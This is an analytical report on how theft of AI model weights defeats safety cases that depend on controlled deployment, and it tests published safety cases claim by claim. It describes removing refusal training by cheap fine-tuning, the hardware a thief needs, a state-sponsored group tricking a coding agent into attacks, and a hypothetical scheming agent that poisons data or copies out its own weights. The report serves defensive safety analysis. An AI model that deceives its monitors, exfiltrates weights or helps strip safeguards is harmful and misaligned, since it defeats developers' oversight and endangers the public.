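# Weight security in AI safety arguments that depend on controlled deployment

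## What controlled deployment protects against, and what is lost when the weights leave

Weight security is the protection of a trained AI model's weights from being copied without the developer's permission. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model outputs for any given input. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research institute RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored as ordinary files, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

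Most developers of the strongest models do not release the weights. They use closed deployment, in which customers send requests to a model running on servers the developer controls. When such a developer argues that a model is safe to offer to the public, the argument tends to rely on controls applied through those servers. The developer filters requests, monitors use, bans accounts and can shut the model off. None of these controls work on a copy running somewhere else. The argument therefore also assumes that nobody outside the company has the weights, though this assumption may never have been written down.

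A hypothetical developer has a closed model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each taking up two bytes. The weights total 2 TB, or two trillion bytes, and fit on a portable hard drive. This size is realistic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the weights.

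### From a customer's request to an answer

Each customer of the hypothetical developer has an account, for which the developer may have checked an identity document or a payment card. When the customer sends the model a request, the server first confirms that the account is in good standing. A classifier, usually a much smaller model trained to recognise prohibited content, then scores the request and can block it. If the request isn't blocked, it goes to the chips that hold the weights, which compute an answer. Another classifier scores the answer before the customer sees it. The servers keep a log, and monitoring software searches it for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as one customer splitting a forbidden task into many harmless-looking questions. Staff follow up on what the software flags and close accounts.

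These protections all operate outside the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped guide, distinguishes them from protections built into the weights (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The main built-in protection is refusal training, in which human raters score the model's answers and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer the raters preferred, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply when it should refuse, and train the model to handle them. At a much earlier stage, they can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge.

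Neither layer stops every attack. One initiative that Bengio and colleagues cite crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models, and some attacks get past filters too. Developers therefore stack the layers, so that a prompt that defeats the refusal training still has to get past the classifiers and escape notice in the log. They also patch vulnerabilities, and on a closed model a patch reaches every user at once.

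A developer's last resort is to withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. The reason was export control rather than an accident or misuse, but the episode shows that a developer can cut off all access to a closed model.

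### Claims about the weights and claims about the deployment

A developer can use a safety case to explain why it considers a model safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a step-by-step argument, backed with evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The nuclear power and aviation industries already use such documents. A safety case has one top claim about outcomes. In the paper's sketch of a case for a model with one trillion parameters, the top claim is, in effect, that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Sub-claims support the top claim, and each needs its own evidence, such as test results or a report by outside testers. The case also states its assumptions, which it relies on without arguing for them. Safety engineers have standard notations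 for drawing all this as a diagram. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until the author's argument shows otherwise.

The phrase "in a given operational context" is easy to skate over. Two safety cases for the same model can share a top claim and fare quite differently after a theft. Suppose that the hypothetical developer is worried about biological weapons. It might argue:

> The model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, even after specialists have fine-tuned it for that purpose.

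This is a weights-level claim. It is meant to hold whoever runs the model and however they run it. Or the developer might argue:

> The model could give such help, but our classifiers block almost every request for it and we close the accounts of people who keep trying, so offering the model through our servers adds little risk.

This is a deployment-specific argument, and it holds only while the model runs under the developer's stated conditions.

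OpenAI came close to a weights-level claim in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models with open weights. It had fine-tuned the models adversarially, retraining them as an attacker might, and according to Bengio and colleagues, it reported that the retrained versions still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A theft would not affect whether such a claim is true, but the claim could still be wrong if someone turns out to be better at retraining than the testers were.

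Developers cannot make weights-level claims about capable models. During 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. For that risk, a developer with such a test result can no longer argue that the model is incapable of causing harm. It has to base its safety argument on how the model is deployed, and that argument depends on the weights being secure, even if the developer doesn't mention it.

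A safety argument that depends on controlled deployment may well not mention weight security. Buhl and colleagues specify in the scope of their sketch that people reach the model through an API (an interface for sending requests from other software) and that an AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff. The assumptions they list cover later gains in capability but not theft. They offer the sketch only as an illustration, so the omission is hardly a failing, but it shows how natural it is to leave theft out.

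### What a thief gains

Once somebody else runs the weights, the safeguards on the developer's servers no longer apply. A case from September 2025 suggests how much that can matter, although nobody stole any weights. Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The operators had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing, so the protections inside the model did not stop them. By Woodward and Rogoyski's account, they delegated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. Anthropic could notice this because the work ran through its own service. If the group had been running its own copy, Anthropic would have had no logs of the activity and could not have stopped it by closing accounts.

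| Protection | Where it sits | What becomes of it in a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Monitoring and review by staff | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Identity checks and bans | Developer's account system | Gone |
| Fixes for newly found weaknesses | Servers, or a new version of the weights | None arrive after the theft |
| Withdrawal of the model | Developer's servers | No effect on the copy |
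| Refusal training | Weights | Present at first, but the thief can remove it |
| Absence of knowledge that the developer kept out of training | Weights | Remains until the thief trains the knowledge in |

The usual way to remove refusal training is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new examples, in this case examples of complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. This takes little work because the model's knowledge of biology or hacking is already in the weights, and the new training only has to reverse a late adjustment to how the model responds.

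Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's safeguards, using models that are now old and fairly small. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, reviews their results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 of computing. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples to undo safety training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safeguards. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service for customers, although a developer can screen or shut down such a service.

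The hypothetical developer's model has about fourteen times as many parameters as Llama 2-Chat 70B. The computation per training example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same job would cost about $3,000 at 2023 prices, plus the extra work of spreading the model over many chips. This estimate is crude, but the true cost would have to be several hundred times higher to deter anyone able to steal the weights.

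Newer work has improved the defences without changing this picture much. Developers have begun to use training methods meant to make a model resist tampering, but Bengio and colleagues still conclude that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining on harmful examples. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review described such retraining as surprisingly easy, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. In the most encouraging result, from 2025, removing harmful examples before training withstood adversarial fine-tuning about ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. So missing knowledge is a much stronger protection than trained refusal. However, a developer that relies on its classifiers has less reason to accept the loss of useful abilities than one that plans to publish the weights. This is presumably part of why Bengio and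 colleagues warn that stolen weights would carry the risks of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations.

The developer also cannot get the copy back. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete files that they find, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files keeps them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes an adversary who strips a model's safeguards and redistributes it at scale. A thief might instead keep the model secret. Anthropic, in its position on open-weight models, suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. The same reasoning applies to a model that a state has stolen.

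Theft of the weights also weakens the deployment that the developer still controls. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, and that these weaknesses would be harder to discover through the closed service, where the provider is watching. A thief would have the same weights that the developer is serving, and could test jailbreaks on them in private, as often as necessary, before using the successful ones against the public service. The thief would still have to get past the classifiers, but the model's refusal training would offer less protection than before.

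### What holds a thief back

To run a model of this size at normal speed, a thief needs enough chips to hold all the weights in their fast memory, with room to spare for intermediate results. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip of recent years, has 80 GB of this memory. The 2 TB of weights would fill 25 H100s, and since servers usually have eight chips each, the thief would need four servers. The later H200 has 141 GB, so two servers would be enough. The thief can also shrink the weights to 500 GB by rounding each parameter to half a byte (quantisation), which loses some quality. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that any of these chips rents for $3 an hour.

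| How the thief runs the model | Size of the weights | Chips (in servers of eight) | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter, 80 GB chips | 2,000 GB | 32 | $96 |
| Two bytes per parameter, 141 GB chips | 2,000 GB | 16 | $48 |
| Half a byte per parameter, 80 GB chips | 500 GB | 8 | $24 |

Even the most expensive of these costs about $70,000 for a month of continuous use. Most amateurs acting alone couldn't afford that, but a well-funded criminal group or a state could. A thief willing to accept slow answers could spend less by keeping the weights in ordinary server memory. Renting carries its own risk for the thief, because the stolen files sit on another company's machines.

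Hardware matters far more to a thief who wants to sell access to the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks chips and economies of scale. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that has not yet been released and offers unusually good performance for its cost. The argument seems right, but it covers only thieves who want to sell access. A team that wants the model for its own break-ins needs to serve only a handful of users.

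A thief also needs technical skill to use stolen weights, but this barrier is falling. The weights are of little use without the software that runs them and a description of the model's architecture, so a thief who has only the weights must steal or reconstruct both. Spreading a trillion parameters over dozens of chips also takes expertise, but users of open-weight models as large as Kimi K3 face the same problem and can solve it openly with public tools.

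A stolen copy becomes outdated because the thief gets no later versions, while freely downloadable models keep improving. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and by October 2026 MIT Technology Review described the gap as only a few months. The thief's advantage over people who use open-weight models is therefore probably short-lived.

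The gap can still be large while it lasts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty of the 41. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report these figures, caution that the closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, unlike the versions customers use. The comparison is still the right one here, because a thief would also run the models without those safeguards.

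### The record so far

The best-known leak of model weights began in February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models of up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked platforms to take copies down, but copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on a laptop. The leak shows how little a developer can do once the files are out. It is poor evidence of how hard it would be to break into a company that shares its weights with no one, because it came from a group Meta had chosen to trust and LLaMA was weak by today's standards.

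Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. But a developer may not notice a theft, or may prefer not to disclose it. Closed models are attractive targets because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open-weight models. Some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research also suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, whom RAND places at the top of a five-level scale.

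Leading AI companies have had other security failures. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, reports that the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code application became public by mistake in March 2026. In August, a federal judge threw out only part of a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI trade secrets, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that a former OpenAI engineer faces trial in January 2027, accused of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights, but all except the Microsoft infiltration concern a company's own staff or its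 own mistakes. A developer that thinks of weight security mainly as keeping strangers out of its network would have overlooked those risks.

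## How to find where a safety argument depends on weight security

A safety case can contain dozens of claims without mentioning theft. To find the ones that depend on secure weights, a reader can ask whether each claim would still be true if an attacker held the weights. This test can miss some dependencies, because a claim can stay true after a theft but no longer support the argument.

### The test

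The first step is to check whether the top claim covers harm done with a stolen copy. If the hypothetical developer claims that its assistant service adds little risk, it could say after a theft that the copy is not part of the service, and the claim would hold however much damage the copy did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining a developer's deployment as responsible for a catastrophe that would have been unlikely without AI systems that belong to the deployment or "originate from" it, as a stolen copy does. If the top claim excludes stolen copies, another document has to cover them.

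The next step is to list the lowest-level claims, which evidence supports directly. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that claims near the top of a safety case tend to be vague, while those lower down are specific enough to prove. The effect of weight theft is therefore easier to determine for "our classifiers block 99 per cent of the test requests" than for "the assistant is safe to offer". The list should also include the stated assumptions and definitions, because an argument can depend on weight security through its definition of an attacker.

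Then picture the attacker concretely. This person has a complete copy running on their own or rented servers, has fine-tuned away the refusals, and can work for months with nobody watching. Give each claim one of three marks:

- **Surviving:** the claim is true of the stolen copy too, and the evidence covers that case.
- **Weakened:** the claim may be true of the stolen copy, but the evidence comes from tests that assumed a less capable attacker or an unaltered model.
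- **Failing:** the claim is false of the stolen copy, or it is true only of the developer's own servers and so says nothing about the copy.

The second half of the definition of "failing" covers claims that remain literally true after a theft but have no bearing on the thief. One example is "We close the account of anyone who keeps asking for prohibited help", since the thief doesn't need an account.

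The last step is to carry the marks up from the sub-claims to the claims they support. A claim that needs all of its sub-claims fails if any one of them fails, but a claim with two independent lines of support can still hold if only one of them fails.

### What theft does to each type of argument

**Lack of capability.** A claim that the model cannot do something dangerous is about the weights themselves, so it can still hold after the weights are stolen. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and require it to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In their standard structure, a red team (people who attack a system to test it) works out how someone could cause harm with an unrestricted model, then designs tasks the model would have to manage for those plans to work. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after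 being fine-tuned for them. Without the fine-tuning, the tests would cover only the model that customers use, and a thief could fine-tune the stolen weights to make a more capable one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), recommends testing models whose safeguards are not suppressing their capabilities, because a stolen model could lose those safeguards. Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities. The paper cites researchers who raised a model's score on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques such as giving it software tools and letting it reason step by step. A developer that had tested the model without these techniques would have badly underestimated it.

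So the claim holds after a theft only if the testers did at least as well as a thief would. A case that follows the template by Goemans and colleagues can fall short of this. The template sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the capability to create unacceptable cyber risk, and it contains no claim about weight theft. It defines inability as holding "even absent any safeguards", so the argument doesn't rely on safeguards that a thief could remove. But the template matches the testers' effort to the attacker they have in mind. Its main example is a technically literate person with no security expertise, up to $1,000 and several weeks. Limited effort may be enough to test what such a person could do with the model.

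Somebody able to steal the weights is likely to have far more resources. The template's list of attackers includes states that spend $1 million to $10 million on an operation and states that spend up to $1 billion, which it equates with OC4 and OC5 respectively on RAND's scale of attackers. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a state might fine-tune on a private collection of software vulnerabilities and get better results than the testers did. They suggest setting the capability thresholds conservatively to allow for this. A claim that rests on light testing is at least weakened if the attacker is a state.

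The branch of the template that covers novel cyberattacks fails outright if the weights are stolen. Nobody can design a test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so the developer monitors how people use the model and watches the wider threat landscape. If a new danger appears, the developer revises the safety case or quickly takes the model offline. It cannot take a stolen copy offline, and Goemans and colleagues note the same problem with open-source models. A case that looks like a pure inability argument therefore relies partly on the developer keeping control of the model.

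An inability claim can also be limited to one setting. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that could not use them if it were only used to sort text into categories, with no room to write out its reasoning. The claim would no longer hold if someone stole the weights and ran the model as a chatbot.

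**Misuse safeguards.** Claims about classifiers, monitoring, bans and refusal training no longer hold if the weights are stolen, for the reasons given earlier. Claims about the outside world are the most likely to hold. For example, a developer might argue that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders and would catch a dangerous one. That screening works the same way whoever runs the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among measures that make society more resilient, but finds little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI risks.

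**Control measures around an untrusted model.** Some safety cases allow for the possibility that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In a control argument, the developer claims that monitoring and other restrictions would stop such a model from causing serious harm. Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that prepares training data for other models inside a company and might poison it. When told to try, the agent succeeds about half the time. The developer then adds automated monitors, which miss 1 per cent of attacks, and human reviewers, who miss 0.5 per cent of the attacks that reach them. About 1.5 per cent of attacks go undetected, and half of those fail through the agent's own mistakes, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75 per cent.

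That figure describes the agent plus its monitors, and a thief takes only the agent. If the thief uses it for similar work without monitors, the relevant figure is the original 50 per cent. The developer's own agent is still monitored, so a claim limited to that agent could still hold if the thief copied the weights without altering the originals. This is why the wording of the top claim has to be settled first.

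Control arguments also have a circularity problem. One danger Balesni and colleagues list is that a scheming model copies its own weights to servers it controls. If an argument is partly meant to show that the model cannot do this, the developer cannot simply assume in that argument that the weights stay put.

**Alignment.** An alignment argument is a case that the model would not try to cause harm even if it could. The tendencies that training produced are stored in the weights, so an unaltered copy still has them. But a thief can retrain the model, so Balesni and colleagues state that all alignment arguments assume the weights are secure from theft and tampering. Their argument from testing also assumes that users have no incentive to search for situations that bring out bad goals, and a thief might have one. An alignment claim is therefore weakened if the thief leaves the model unaltered,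 and fails if the thief retrains it. Since retraining is cheap, a cautious reader should mark the claim as failing.

Promises to respond to misuse by patching a weakness, banning a user or withdrawing the model all fail once the weights are stolen, because the developer can take these steps only on its own service. The test for a promise to improve security later is whether the improvement will come before the theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one developer that will protect its weights more strongly "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures are meant to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. But the weights exist before anyone tests them, and later security improvements don't protect a copy that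 has already been stolen. The policy had no measurable security thresholds, so the review gave it no credit for them.

### A worked example

In May 2025, researchers including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, argue that the safeguards keep the risk low. Their case has four main claims, slightly shortened here:

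- **C0:** The assistant does not increase risk in class X above a threshold T.
- **C1:** The only way it could do so is through pathway Y.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the assistant will not push risk through pathway Y above T.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts.

X and Y are placeholders. X might be biological attacks, and Y might be a novice making a particular pathogen with the assistant's help.

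Most of the paper supports C2. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. Closing the red team's accounts would disrupt the experiment, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results. An "uplift model" then converts the delay into risk. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is

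$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The result that matters is the difference in risk with and without the assistant.

Safeguards enter the model only as lost time. If a novice needs answers to *r* requests and would make *Q* a day, the work takes *r/Q* days without safeguards. With them, it takes *E(r)* days longer to reach the same chance of success:

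$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose that a novice needs 100 answers, makes five requests a day and would lose 60 days to the safeguards (all invented numbers). The job then takes 80 days instead of 20, and many novices would give up. For anyone with a stolen copy of the model, *E(r)* is zero and the job takes 20 days.

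The table applies the theft test to C1, C3 and the lowest-level claims under C2.

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Pathway Y is the only route to unacceptable risk | Weakened | Depends on whether the capability tests covered what a thief could do |
| C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Failing | True only of the developer's servers |
| C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what attackers on pathway Y would ask | Surviving | The task needs the same information |
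| C2.2.1.3: The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones | Failing | The copy runs without the deployed safeguards |
| C2.2.1.4: Red-team members are more competent than novice attackers | Weakened | A thief is not a novice |
| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in deployment as it did in testing | Weakened | A thief can retrain it |
| C2.2.2: The time lost to bans is estimated cautiously | Failing | The thief loses no time to bans |
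| C2.2.3: The uplift model does not understate current risk | Failing | *E(r)* falls to zero |
| C2.2.4: The worst-case forecast is an upper bound for at least a month | Weakened | It allows for useless safeguards, but not for extra or more capable attackers |
| C2.3: Forecast risk is below T | Failing | The forecast starts from working safeguards |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place | Failing | They are absent from the copy |

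Strictly speaking, C2 as a whole is still true after a theft, because it begins with "if the safeguards stay in place" and theft only makes that condition false. Someone who tested only the four main claims could therefore pass C2, which takes up most of the paper, and would have to notice that C3 alone must now account for theft.

Clymer and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for C3. One is the developer's own procedural commitments, which don't constrain someone who steals the weights. The other is a single line stating that no actor outside the developer "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". Stealing the weights is the most thorough way to remove safeguards, so this line has to rule out theft, but it doesn't mention weights, attackers or security measures. The claim about motivation is doubtful for any leading closed model, because these models are so expensive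 to develop. The claim about capability depends on how well the developer protects its systems, for which they give no evidence. The earlier 2024 framework, which has the same lead author, uses "AI system weights are secure from human actors" as an example of a claim that a developer should justify before analysing how its systems behave.

C1 hides the dependency differently. The paper's summary states it more narrowly than the full version, as the claim that the assistant cannot pose risks in class X "aside from helping novice actors" along pathway Y. The paper defines a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anyone who can break into a leading AI company and steal 2 TB of weights is probably better equipped than that. C1 therefore excludes the most likely thieves from the analysis, based on experts' judgement of the capability tests. That judgement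 may be right, but to rely on it after a theft, the developer would need to know that the experts had considered a well-funded group retraining the model for its own purposes, as well as one using the assistant as offered.

If the thief publishes the weights, the safety argument must also account for novices again. At the earlier estimate of $24 an hour for running the hypothetical developer's compressed model, a budget of $30,000 would pay for 1,250 hours, or about 52 days of continuous use. The paper defines a serious attempt as one involving more than two weeks of effort. A novice would still need help to set up the software, but could afford to run the model without safeguards throughout such an attempt.

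### Why the one-month response stops working

The safeguards may become less effective after release, when many more people look for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues address this with three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below T, keeps testing the safeguards during deployment, and corrects any dangerous deployment within one month. The developer could correct it by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

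To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, somebody releases a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. Attempts already under way then speed up. Averaged over many runs, risk rises past T three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer needs only one month to cut off access, so it acts in time.

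The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. But within its limits, the reasoning is sound for a service the developer controls.

A theft followed by publication would start out much like the simulated jailbreak, since novices would suddenly have the model without its safeguards. At the end of the month, the developer can restrict access to its own service, but people with the copy keep using it. In the simulation, risk that nobody corrects keeps rising past T and levels off at a new, higher level. With a stolen copy, the risk would therefore become unacceptable after the three months, however quickly the developer responded. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a plain-language summary of the work, describes the available responses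 as improving the safeguards or otherwise modifying the deployment, neither of which affects the copy.

Even the three-month delay could be an overestimate. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts, but a published copy of a leading model might attract people who had stayed away from a monitored service. If the thief keeps the copy private, the simulation provides little information about the danger, because it models only novices. The month also starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. The developer usually relies on continued testing of its own safeguards for warning, and those tests would show nothing unusual after a theft.

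### Two papers that name the dependency

In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues listed the main assumptions behind each type of argument. For control arguments, these include that the weights "are secured against tampering or theft". They explain that a control argument assumes the control measures are always in use, and a thief could run the system without them. Somebody could also do this after a leak of the key insights needed to reproduce the model, so protecting the weights is necessary but not sufficient. They also want security to match the interest of likely attackers, including insiders and states. Their assumptions for inability arguments do not include secure weights, which fits the result of the theft test as long as the inability claim is not limited to one setting.

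Even so, the dependency is barely visible in the paper's own example. In the text outline of the safety case for the data-preparing agent, the closest statement of it is the claim that the control protocol "will remain consistent and effective over time". A reader with only the outline would probably take this to be about tired reviewers or outdated monitors. Applying the theft test would still reveal the dependency, because the claim plainly fails for a stolen copy running without the protocol.

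Shah and colleagues give weight security a more prominent place in their plan for preventing misuse. They treat it as a separate mitigation, alongside refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions, because an attacker with the weights may be able to get around many of the others. Treating it separately makes the dependency hard to overlook, since somebody has to design the security measures and show that they work.

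Shah and colleagues also include theft among the routes that a red team should consider, along with attacks through the ordinary interface and through a fine-tuning service. The red team starts from the written safety case, picks out the key assumptions and looks for conditions under which they fail. A red team that applied this procedure to the 2025 safety case should find the line about outsiders removing safeguards. However, the four kinds of test that Shah and colleagues describe all target the model and its safeguards, through methods such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. None of them involves trying to steal the weights, so a developer could run all four and still have no evidence for the line about outsiders.

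## Deciding which files and copies the security claim must cover

A developer whose safety case depends on weight security has to list the versions and copies of the model that its security claim covers, and it needs a consistent way to decide what belongs on the list. A company that trains a large model ends up with many versions of it and several copies of each, and some versions are more dangerous than the one customers use. Nobody could check the claim "Our model weights are secure" without knowing which of these it covers.

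### The inclusion test

For each item, ask:

> Could someone holding this item, with stated resources, obtain the dangerous capability without the safeguards?

The dangerous capability is the one the safety case is about, which for the hypothetical developer is giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The thief's resources need stating because the answer depends on them. Suppose the developer assumes a thief with $1 million, six months, a team that knows how to fine-tune large models, and access to anything public, including open-weight models. This budget is ample for altering a model but far too small for training one of this size. NTIA, a technology policy agency within the US Department of Commerce, notes that customising a model typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training a new one, and expects the gap to widen.

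The test needs adjusting for a state that could train a comparable model itself, because a thief with a billion dollars to spend could pass it even if the stolen file were empty. For such attackers, the developer should ask whether the item gets them the capability much sooner or more cheaply than they could get it without the item. The same comparison excludes from the claim any items that are no more dangerous than a free download. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar exemption for models less capable than one whose parameters are already public.

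Untested items should go on the list, even though this wastes some security effort when a file is harmless. If the list omits a dangerous file, the security claim can be true even when a thief has everything they need.

### Versions of the model

The released model passes the test easily, since a thief could remove its refusals for a few thousand dollars. The base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had any safety training, has no refusals to remove. It is harder to use because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, and it lacks the skills that later training adds. A team that can fine-tune large models could supply some of that training, so the base model passes too.

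The most convenient version of a model for a thief is one the developer has already trained to refuse less. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company makes such a variant of each production model it tests. Staff use the variants to measure dangerous capabilities in fields like biology, where the ordinary model would refuse, and to produce training data for classifiers. The variant Anthropic assessed refused almost nothing, even when instructed to refuse. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights.

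A thief who can fine-tune gains only a little from stealing this variant instead of the released model. The thief saves some money and a few days' work, and the developer's retraining has probably damaged the model's abilities less than the thief's would. People who receive the file from the thief and couldn't have retrained a model themselves gain much more. The list also has to identify each variant exactly. Anthropic introduces its assessment as covering a version of Claude Opus 4.5, but the heading above the results names Opus 4.6.

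During training, the developer regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run. If the whole run costs $300 million, a thief with $1 million could pay for only the last third of a percent, so they couldn't finish training from most checkpoints. Whether the security claim must cover one of these checkpoints therefore depends on what it can do after some fine-tuning. Early checkpoints should not be capable enough to need covering. Checkpoints from the end of the run are probably almost as capable as the finished model, and they exist before anyone has tested that model.

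The same goes for finished models that the developer never releases. In February, Anthropic wrote that none of its internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6, its best commercial model. By August that had changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its second risk report that it had an internal model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that it had no plans to release Model 2. Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. A safety case for a product might reasonably leave out such a model, but then another document has to cover its theft.

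Product names don't reliably show which weights are on disk. A security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but has broader blocking classifiers. Anthropic has released Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

Other items are less clear-cut:

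- **Compressed copies** pass unless tests show that the compression destroyed the dangerous capability. They are also easier to carry off.
- **Partial copies** are hard to judge. A model with a quarter of its layers missing would probably produce nonsense, but a thief might be able to repair it with further training. The developer can find out by deleting parts of its own model and giving a team $1 million to restore it. Pieces also add up, so a thief who takes a twentieth of the weights every week has all of them after 20 weeks.
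- **Adapters**, the small add-ons that LoRA produces, are useless without the model they modify. An adapter that removes refusals fails the test by itself, but passes if the thief already has the main weights.
- **Customer fine-tunes** pass or fail with the model they started from if the service stores them as complete copies, and count as adapters if it stores only the changes. A developer can limit the problem by choosing which models customers may fine-tune. In February, the most capable one on Anthropic's list was Haiku 4.5, which didn't require the company's stronger protections.
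- **Smaller models trained on the large one's outputs** need their own capability tests. A model with 30 billion parameters would take up 60 GB and run on a single 80 GB chip, so if it has inherited the dangerous capability, many more people could use a stolen copy. (Outsiders can train on the same outputs by buying access, which a claim about weights does not cover.)

The security claim does not need to cover the classifiers' own weights, because a model that only recognises requests to design a pathogen cannot design one itself. But a thief could use those weights to practise jailbreaks in private, as with the main weights. The developer's estimate of how much its classifiers block would then be less reliable, so the part of the safety case that makes that estimate should cover theft of the classifier weights.

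A related item is the store of dangerous answers that a developer may accumulate when it uses a reduced-refusal model to test for dangerous knowledge or to write training data for classifiers. These files contain no weights, but someone who copied the best answers would have part of the model's capability without needing chips to run it.

### Places where copies sit

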